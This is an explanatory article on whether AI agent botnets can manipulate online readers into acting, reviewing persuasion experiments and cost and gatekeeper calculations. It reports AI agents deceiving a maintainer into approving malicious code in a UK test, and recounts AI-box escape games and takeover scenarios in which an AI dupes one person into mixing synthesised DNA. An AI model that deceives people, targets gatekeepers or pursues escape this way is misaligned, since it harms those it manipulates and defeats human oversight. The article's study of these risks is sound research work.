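# Can an AI botnet manipulate people through what they read online?

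## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or an online account. An AI botnet is a set of online accounts that such agents run towards a shared goal. The accounts post and reply as ordinary users do, and readers may not know they are automated. Whether such a botnet can manipulate its readers depends partly on the new technology. It also depends on how often something a stranger wrote changes what a person thinks or does, which is an old question about propaganda, advertising and fraud.

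The claim is that an agent posts something, a person reads it, and the person then does something that helps the agent. Suppose an agent's goal is to stop a wind farm, and the local council will reconsider the plan if 500 residents sign a petition. The agent opens an account on a town forum under the name of an invented resident and writes that the turbines will keep people awake at night. A real resident reads the post, turns against the wind farm and signs the petition.

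The agent had to publish a message there, the message had to reach a real person, it had to change that person's mind, and the person had to act. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, the number of posts doesn't show how many people read them, and a reader who agrees may still never sign anything.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) shows how many people can drop out between one step of the chain and the next. It uses a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, since a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In a survey experiment, where participants had no easy way to avoid the message, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition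 by about 13 percentage points. The researchers also bought advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, but only 73 conversations, fewer than one per hundred people reached, got as far as two statements from the user. Reading a forum post takes less effort than having a conversation, so the loss there may be smaller, but its size can't be inferred from the 13-point effect.

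The step from opinion to action is just as uncertain. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions, then recorded what participants thought of the petition and whether they signed it with a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the conversation that moved opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 1 would mean a perfect match. An exploratory analysis suggests one explanation, which is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already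 had. If that is right, AI can sometimes get people to act without changing their opinions, for example by prompting a resident who already dislikes the wind farm to sign a petition against it.

However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), a review that drew on 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Also, with only fifteen versions and eight versions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. But even if attitudes are a good guide to which message works best, they don't show how much it affects what people do, which has to be measured directly.

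Earlier writing on AI and propaganda mostly looked at how text changes beliefs, and not at what people then do. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists what a propagandist needs: a capable language model, access to it, a means of distributing the text, and an audience whose beliefs the text can affect. Stopping at belief is reasonable for propaganda, because its aim is often to change opinions. But an agent that needs a signature, a payment or an approval gains nothing unless someone acts on the belief.

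### Whose goal it is

It also matters whether anyone asked for the signatures. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that gives a botnet its goal, might tell it to turn the town against the wind farm by posting on the forum. Or a developer might tell an agent to secure a grid connection for a solar park. The agent might work out that the wind farm is first in the queue and, without being asked, start posting against it to get the connection.

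Nearly all the evidence concerns operators, partly because researchers who test whether a model can change minds tell it to try. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but did not ask for such tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, an automated check found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. The second condition is closer to an agent that picks its own methods, but the researchers still chose the goal and supplied the person to persuade. An agent acting on its own would have to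 choose the goal and find the person itself.

The literature on influence operations (covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience) also focuses on human propagandists, because it developed around them. Until recently, there were few cases of AI systems deceiving people without being instructed to. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AI agents tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code during a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to the article, the institute said such uninstructed deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

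Some of the operator evidence should also apply to an agent working alone. Readers cannot see who set the goal behind a post, so the same text should change about as many minds in either case. Whether an agent would try this unprompted, and whom it would target, are separate questions. An operator who wants to swing a vote needs many readers, but an agent with a narrow task may need to persuade only a gatekeeper, one person whose approval or action is enough. An average over thousands of survey participants is a poor guide to whether one particular person will give in.

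### Bots, persuasion and manipulation

The word "bot" also covers programs that are older and cruder than AI agents. A scripted bot follows fixed rules. It might post the same sentence about turbines from forty accounts at nine every morning. Platforms have caught such accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike to be independent. An account run by a language model can word every post differently, keep up a consistent persona for months, and answer a neighbour who asks which street it lives on. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make this contrast in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), and use "swarm" for coordinated AI accounts that adapt as they go. Much of their paper is about what such systems could do, and they say the eventual impact is not settled.

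Their article also applies "botnet" to the Russian accounts that people operated on Twitter in 2016, and in computer security the word means a network of hijacked machines. An AI botnet is neither of these. It has also become harder for outsiders to tell the types apart. A member of a research team that has warned about swarms writes in Stuff (2026) that researchers have lost access to the platform data they need to detect and monitor this kind of manipulation.

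For persuasion and manipulation, the most useful published definitions come from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. AI output counts as manipulative when it meets three conditions:

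1. It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's autonomy in deciding, or the quality or integrity of their decision.

Deception is the special case of manipulation in which the output plants a false belief. A post that cites a real noise measurement is rational persuasion, and a post that invents a sick child is deception. A post that plays on parents' guilt can be manipulation even if it contains no false statements.

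The invented resident is a harder case. Suppose every fact in the post is true and only the author is fake. Whether the post degrades anyone's decision then depends on how much weight readers give to its coming from a neighbour. In the experiment on college tuition, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and found no detectable difference in how far opinions moved. A lie about identity may therefore add nothing to a message's persuasive effect. But the experiment used private chats about national policy, and the result could well be different on a local forum, where being a neighbour gives a poster credibility.

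El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Experiments also have trouble separating the two. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive" efficacy because a participant who changed position may have responded to honest argument, to a manipulative tactic or to both. In their policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the model not told to, yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two in changed beliefs or in actions. Most figures for AI's effect on people's opinions therefore measure persuasion, without showing how much of it was manipulation.

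### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in their ratings comes from the conversation or from chance.

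In the wind farm example, with invented numbers, a researcher recruits 1,000 residents and randomly assigns 500 to read the agent's post and 500, the control group, to read a notice about library opening hours. Before reading, both groups' average agreement with the statement "The council should reject the wind farm" is 40 out of 100. Afterwards, it is 49 in the group that read the post and 42 in the control group. The effect of the post is 7 points (49 minus 42) rather than 9, since the control group also rose by 2, perhaps because of that day's news or because people answer differently the second time.

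The researcher then offers everyone the petition. In the first group 60 people sign, or 12%, compared with 35, or 7%, in the control group. The effect is 5 percentage points, or one extra signature for every 20 readers. These points measure a share of people, unlike the earlier 7-point effect, which is an average movement along a scale. With groups this small, chance makes the signing effect uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points. This is one reason the better studies recruit thousands of people. In a follow-up survey a month later, the groups average 45 and 42, so 3 of the 7 points remain. Real effects fade in a similar way. Of the 13 points that Chen and colleagues found for college tuition, about 5 were left after five weeks.

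A measured effect also depends on what the control group saw. In the Google DeepMind studies, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the results show what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided written material. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that unusually effective cards may partly explain why the model looked weakest on health.

A cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is, but their ratings don't show whether it changed what they think or do. One resident can find the post about turbines very convincing without changing their opinion, while another finds it unconvincing but signs the petition a week later. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's 2024 risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings, and cite earlier research in which a message's perceived effectiveness rarely matched its actual effect. A finding that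 people rate AI text as highly as human text, or higher, is therefore weak evidence about the third link and no evidence about the fourth.

Even a good experiment usually starts with the second link already in place, because the researcher pays people to read. Suppose the forum shows the agent's post to 10,000 people and one in a hundred reads it properly. At the experimental rate, those 100 readers yield five extra signatures, so the agent would need a million views to collect its 500. The experimental rate is probably too high as well. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in their survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was about 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about video rather than forum posts, but at 14% the five signatures would become fewer than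 one.

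## The theoretical argument: why an agent might work through readers

An AI agent can write a petition, but it can't sign one as a resident of the town. It has no vote, and it can't carry a parcel or stand up at a council meeting. People can do all of this, so an agent may get further by persuading someone than by working alone. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some goals require something an agent lacks, such as an official's approval, money, a credential, a vote or a physical action.
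2. People hold these things, and some will use them to the agent's benefit if the right message reaches them.
3. An agent with online accounts can post to many people at very little cost.
4. Readers therefore give the agent an additional route to its goal.

This argument doesn't show that the route often works, or that an agent would prefer it to the alternatives. An agent that wants a grid connection for a solar park could also improve the application or ask its operator to call the grid company. Although posting is easy, getting people to read the posts may not be. How much the argument matters depends on how many readers respond and how many the agent needs, and the people who developed the idea made very different assumptions about both.

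### Where the idea comes from

One proposal for keeping advanced AI safe was to run it on sealed hardware and let it communicate only with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that an AI that thought faster and better than any human could talk its way out through a text-only terminal. He tested this in two games in 2002, playing the AI himself in a private online chat with a volunteer "gatekeeper" who could release it. Each game lasted at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky owed him $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July.

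Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, a release counts only if the gatekeeper does it knowingly, and neither player may reveal anything but the outcome. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he played five games and claims to have won more than one. Other people have played too, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing.

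These games are weak evidence about real guards. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* estimates that the "AI" wins about half the time, but expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk a real prison guard into releasing him. A guard could lose his job, while a player who gives in loses a few dollars at most. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy rule prevents anyone else from checking what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The setting is also very different from a forum, because the gatekeeper has agreed to two hours of private argument.

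The rules let only the gatekeeper decide whether to release the AI. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax, a real AI might only have to persuade a night janitor with a phone. In another of his scenarios, recounted in the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an AI designs DNA sequences and emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then needs to find just one person, among everyone online, who will receive the vials and mix them after being paid, blackmailed or fooled.

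The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) and remarks that finding a gullible internet user and getting that person to follow simple instructions takes no more than human skill. His own account of "social manipulation" assumes far more skill. He lists it among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, and suggests that an AI could use it to escape confinement, recruit human helpers and sway governments. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with that much social skill would succeed almost by definition, so the account doesn't show whether a weaker system would.

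The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. By the same reasoning, there may be a limit to what a stranger's text can get people to do, however clever its author.

Later writers assumed less capable systems. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered software that people use to persuade one another, which need not have goals of its own. He expected the tools and the defences against them to improve slowly, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. But he thought small gains could matter, for example if a program made people's requests 30% more likely to succeed. He expected such tools to learn faster than earlier propagandists could, because they would get quick feedback from millions of conversations. He also speculated about something close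 to an AI botnet, a computer virus that would trick people through conversation almost as well as a human con artist and spread further as it acquired more computing power.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that people should not be easy to push into important actions after brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. She reasoned that evolution probably favored human ancestors who could manipulate others and resist manipulation themselves. She thought friends and partners had much more influence, partly because they spend so much time with a person. On that view, the danger comes from AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months.

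Barnes estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% for a persuasive companion, 30% for an assistant that people trust over their friends on questions they can't check, and 15% for an AI that could win people's trust even after a warning that it might be lying. She called the numbers "very made-up".

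Barnes expected contact such as a single forum post from a stranger to achieve little. An account that has posted as a friendly neighbour for six months could achieve more, because readers may have come to trust it. In her pessimistic scenario for about 2026, bots are very hard to tell from ordinary users, and governments can easily fake a majority opinion online. Even so, she thought persuasion as a separate problem was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes.

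### The mass route

An agent can try to reach so many people that a very low response rate is enough. The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. Suppose a botnet's posts against the wind farm receive 1,000,000 impressions, where an impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen, and suppose each impression reaches a different person. One in ten reads the post. Among those readers, opposition to the wind farm rises by 3 percentage points, and 2% of the people who changed their minds sign the petition:

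1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 60 people

At this rate, the agent would need more than eight million impressions to get 500 signatures. A town forum can't supply that many, because the town doesn't have eight million residents. If the council wanted only 50 objections before reopening the plan, 60 people would be enough.

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so errors in them compound. If one in a hundred people reads the post instead of one in ten, the number who sign falls from 60 to 6. If the shares who read, change their minds and act are each a third of what the calculation assumes, about two people sign, and if each is three times what it assumes, 1,620 do. The result is therefore little more than a guess until someone has measured all three shares.

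The calculation also leaves out readers who already opposed the wind farm. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures seemed to come from people who already agreed with the petition. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 readers already oppose the wind farm, and the posts prompt one in 200 of them to sign. That adds 200 signatures, more than three times as many as the posts gain by changing minds.

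### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues published a version of the mass calculation that includes the cost of getting people's attention. They compared political video advertisements with chatbot conversations and calculated what a campaign would pay for each additional person who supported its policy. They call this the cost per persuaded voter, although they measured policy support, not votes.

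They recruited people to talk to the chatbots in three ways. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which produced 55 conversations. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment, so gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, reduced it to $48.

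For video, they used a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign practitioners gave them for the 2024 election. They assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in ordinary life. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect on support | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated total at large scale |
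|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 people, from 42 million viewers in a month |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | No separate estimate |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 people, from showing the advertisement to 130 million adults |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 people, from all 110,000 US users |

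The chatbots look cheaper because Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1% of its survey value, the lowest figure any of their experts gave, but left the chatbots' effect at 100%. They acknowledge that this could overstate what a chatbot would achieve. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots' effect were also cut to 14%, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter, though nobody has measured the right discount for a conversation.

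The totals in the last column are also small for such large audiences. The researchers concluded that mass persuasion by chatbots was not yet a substantially greater threat than the methods campaigns already use.

A botnet would avoid some of these costs because it wouldn't have to buy advertisements or pay people to talk. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatbots, but they did not test this. The botnet would then depend on the platform to show its posts and on people to read them, which the advertising budget had paid for. The cost also rises if the agent needs people to act. If 2% of persuaded people act, as in the wind farm calculation, a cost of $48 per changed mind becomes $2,400 per signature. For that money, it might be simpler to hire someone to collect signatures in the street.

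### The objection from demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They say there is already more false content online than anyone could read, and the limit on its influence is how much of it people want and notice. If so, a machine that produces more of it would add little to that influence.

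They make similar points about quality and personalisation. *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, says more polished text may look less authentic, which can work against whoever produces it. Better text generation also does little to improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person. And tailoring a message has limited effect on most recipients because they don't pay attention to it. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later applied the argument to voting and again found the concerns overblown.

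One part of this case, the 2023 claim that nobody had shown AI to make content more persuasive, is out of date. Experiments since then have found large effects from conversations with AI, but they paid people to take part, so they don't address the point about attention. In the wind farm calculation, doubling the number of posts doubles the result only if people also read twice as much about wind farms. Otherwise, the new posts mostly compete with the old ones.

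The attention problem is less severe for a botnet that crowds out other people's posts. If a forum shows ten posts a day about the wind farm and the botnet writes eight of them, residents will mostly read the botnet's side without spending any more time on the subject. Crowding out other posts is easier on a small forum than on a national platform, but a small forum has fewer people to persuade.

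Even people who pay attention may not change their minds. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. Chen and colleagues cite this review to justify assuming that an advertisement keeps only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. On that assumption, a million views would change 500 minds, and if 2% of those people acted, the campaign would gain ten signatures. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, it would gain 140. The illustrative figure of 60 falls between the two, but viewers had to sit through the video advertisements, whereas people can scroll past a post.

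Voters may be unusually hard to persuade in general elections, because many have settled loyalties and hear from both sides for months. Residents who have never thought about a local planning dispute may be easier to persuade, and an agent could choose issues of that kind. This makes a 3-point shift more plausible for the wind farm than for a presidential candidate, though choosing a local issue doesn't increase the number of people who read the post.

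### The gatekeeper route

The usual reply is that an agent may not need a large audience. Suppose it wants a software project to accept a piece of code, and any one of 50 maintainers can approve it. The agent writes to all of them, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing (these numbers are again illustrative). If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The agent therefore has about a 92% chance of getting at least one approval, even though each maintainer will probably refuse.

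The result depends heavily on the 5%, on the decisions being independent, and on the agent being free to keep trying. Changing any of these assumptions can lower it a great deal:

| Assumption about the 50 approaches | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each person has a 5% chance of agreeing, independently | 92% |
| Each has a 1% chance | 39% |
| Each has a 0.1% chance | 5% |
| Half the time a warning reaches everyone and all refuse; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 50% |
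| Each has a 5% chance, but every refusal carries a 10% risk of a report that stops the agent | 34% |
| Two people must both agree, and the agent approaches 50 such pairs | 12% |

In the case with the warning, the average chance per person is still 5%, but the overall chance falls by almost half because the maintainers' decisions are no longer independent. Such a warning is realistic because maintainers of one project talk to each other. Once one of them recognises a suspicious message, the other 49 may hear about it within the hour. Fifty people at unconnected organisations would be a better target, but only if each can grant what the agent wants.

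Some goals can't be achieved by persuading just one person. One resident can't supply 500 signatures, and one legislator usually can't pass a law. Other goals can be, but only a few people have the power to grant them. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that modestly superhuman persuasion would be enough if an AI aimed it at the leaders of AI companies, but there are only a handful of those leaders. With five targets and a 5% chance of persuading each, an agent would succeed about 23% of the time. It would need to be much more persuasive to succeed as often as an agent with 50 targets.

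At the other extreme, almost anyone could do the task, such as receiving a parcel or, in Yudkowsky's scenario, mixing the contents of some vials. An agent can search for one willing person by posting widely. If a million people see a request and each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying it out, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. No experiment with a few thousand participants could detect a response that rare. An agent that needs only one person, and can use anyone, could therefore succeed even when the average effect looks like zero.

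The objection about attention applies less to gatekeepers. A maintainer or a planning officer has to read incoming messages as part of the job, whereas a resident can ignore a forum. But a gatekeeper's time is limited too, and if many agents write to the same people, each message is likely to get less of it.

It is less clear that working through readers avoids the objection that persuasion is weak. If none of the 50 maintainers would have approved the code without the agent's message, then a 5% chance of agreement is a 5-percentage-point effect on behaviour. That is 100 times the effect on opinion that Chen and colleagues assumed for a campaign video. But the two requests are very different, because a voter has to abandon a preference, while a maintainer only has to believe that the code is sound, as maintainers do with strangers' code every week. Fraud works in a similar way, since a clerk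 can pay a false invoice without changing any opinion about invoices.

On the other hand, checking requests is part of a gatekeeper's job, and a careful gatekeeper will test the code regardless of the message. Evidence about voters can't settle which of these considerations matters more. That would require data on how often real gatekeepers agree to requests they should refuse, which the theoretical writings don't contain.

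## Experiments with a single written message

The wind farm calculation assumed that opposition rises by 3 percentage points among people who read a post. Experiments with a single written message can replace that guess with a measurement. Participants read one short text, usually about 200 words, and then give their opinion without a chance to reply, which is close to how people read a forum post. The best-known of these experiments used models released between 2020 and early 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results show what AI could already do then.

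### Propaganda and policy arguments

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, with propaganda from real covert campaigns. The team took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other topics as examples of the style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on the same topic as the original.

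In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with a one-sentence summary of each article, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. As a control, they also gave their opinion on the other four topics without reading about them. Agreement was 24.4% without an article, 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after the original propaganda.

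With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of its 18 articles didn't make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the original propaganda. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a clearer statement of the main point and better-written examples, agreement reached 46.4%. Agreement was highest, at 52.7%, when they used these better prompts and counted only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic. But they identified those articles from the survey results, which a propagandist wouldn't have before publishing. The top result out of three is also likely to be partly luck, so 52.7% is probably too high.

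Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found effects that look much smaller. In three experiments in November and December 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages and members of the public wrote others, while a control group read about an unrelated subject such as the history of skiing. The AI messages raised support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the increases were 1.8 points with AI messages and 2.4 with human ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third experiment, which had no human messages, the AI messages raised support for policies such as a carbon tax and paid parental leave by 3.2 points on average.

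The difference between 19 points and 3 is partly due to the units. Goldstein and colleagues counted people who agreed, so a reader who moved from neutral to agreement counted in full, though that is only 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The topics also differed. Most Americans have heard many arguments about gun control, but few probably had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for a wall. The survey question also repeated the claim that people had just read. They didn't need to trust the article to accept the claim. Only 38.7% found the original propaganda trustworthy, while 47.4% agreed with its main point.

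In the wind farm case, the likely effect depends on what the agent writes. A claim that the developer hid a noise report may have an effect closer to that of the propaganda articles, because readers have no earlier opinion about it. A shift of 2 to 4 points on the scale is more realistic if the agent argues against wind power in a town that has debated the subject for years.

In an exploratory analysis, Bai and colleagues also found that the AI messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy. Each additional 10 points of prior support added about half a point to the effect. In the petition experiments, by contrast, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition. Those experiments used conversations, in which an AI can answer a sceptic's objections, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

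The style of the messages limits what these experiments can show about a forum. Readers thought the AI authors were better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, but less inclined to tell stories. Words such as "I" made up 0.66% of the human messages and 0.01% of the AI messages. A botnet posing as local residents would probably write about sleepless nights and worried children, which models can do on request. These experiments therefore tested a kind of message that such a botnet might rarely use.

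Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested whether 697 people in the UK, Australia, Canada, the US and Ireland could tell true tweets from false ones, when some were written by real users and others by GPT-3. According to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by people and 0.89 for those by GPT-3. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and participants did well with both. They also knew that some of the tweets were false. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such warning and may check less carefully.

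### Larger models

Experiments with GPT-3 would be a poor guide to a botnet running on current models if a message's effect depended heavily on the ability of the model that wrote it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Their count is a common measure of a model's size. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models at the time. Their makers had not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters as a cautious minimum.

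In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults gave their view on one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. Some first read a message written by an AI model, some read one written by a person, and the control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), whether from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many additional parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a freely available model with about 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

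The researchers suggest that single messages may soon reach a practical ceiling, but this depends on which curve describes the data. A logarithmic curve never levels off. For a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the size they assumed for the largest models, it predicts a gain of about 5.8 points. In an exploratory analysis, a curve that flattens sooner fitted the data best, and it predicts a gain of only 1.25 points. But the two curves had similar errors (1.40 and 1.47) when the researchers used them to predict the results of a model they had left out. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling.

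The returns may diminish because larger models were more persuasive mainly by doing the task properly. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were in readable English, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Once they accounted for these scores, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so a better model can't gain more in this way. But the researchers did not experimentally control size or the scores, so something else that improves with size could produce the same pattern.

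The choice of message mattered more than the choice of model. The standard deviation of effects was about 1 point across models, after adjusting for model size, and about 3.4 points across individual messages. If the message effects follow a bell curve, the best of three messages would beat the average by about 2.9 points, as much as using a model ten times larger would add.

It is hard to tell which message is best. Bai and colleagues had people choose the most persuasive of five AI messages. Across two experiments, the chosen messages did only 0.9 points better than randomly selected ones, a gain that just missed statistical significance. A botnet could post many versions and count the likes, but the likes might come from people who already agreed.

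The diminishing returns to size don't rule out larger gains by other means, such as additional training. None of the 24 models had special training in persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, reports that some kinds of additional training allowed a smaller open model to match or beat a much larger one at persuasion.

For someone building a botnet, it may matter more that a small model is persuasive enough. A model of 7 billion parameters can run on a good home computer, where no AI company can monitor its output or close the account. The model also doesn't need elaborate preparation. In a pilot study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a basic 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 publicly available examples of instructions and answers. Its messages were about as persuasive as those from the version Meta had prepared with its own methods.

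### Tailoring the message to the reader

An agent that knows something about its readers could write each of them a different message. This is hard to do in a public forum post, which everyone sees in the same form, but possible in private messages or replies to particular people.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested such tailoring with GPT-4 and 8,587 people in the US. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and political party. GPT-4 then wrote some of them a message of about 200 words based on between one and nine of these facts. Others received a generic message or, as a check, one that GPT-4 had tailored to false facts. The control group read no message. The effects on agreement, in percentage points, were:

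| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, a message tailored to true facts did not perform significantly differently from the generic message, but on China and NATO the generic message did significantly better. Using more facts didn't help either. A rough calculation from the reported p-value puts the average benefit of tailoring between about −3.6 and 0.8 points (95% confidence interval), so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

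Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may work on most people. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or its messages may have relied on stereotypes that put off real members of those groups.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion from seven studies with a total of 1,788 participants. They tailored messages to psychological traits instead of demographic facts. In one study, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants compared the two, and more extraverted people tended to prefer the one written for extraverts. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

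Preferring one advertisement to another is different from changing one's mind. A later study in the series came closer to normal reading, because each of its 320 participants saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement and one version of a political speech about climate change, instead of two versions side by side. They still rated a message as more effective when it matched their personality or politics, but the match had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

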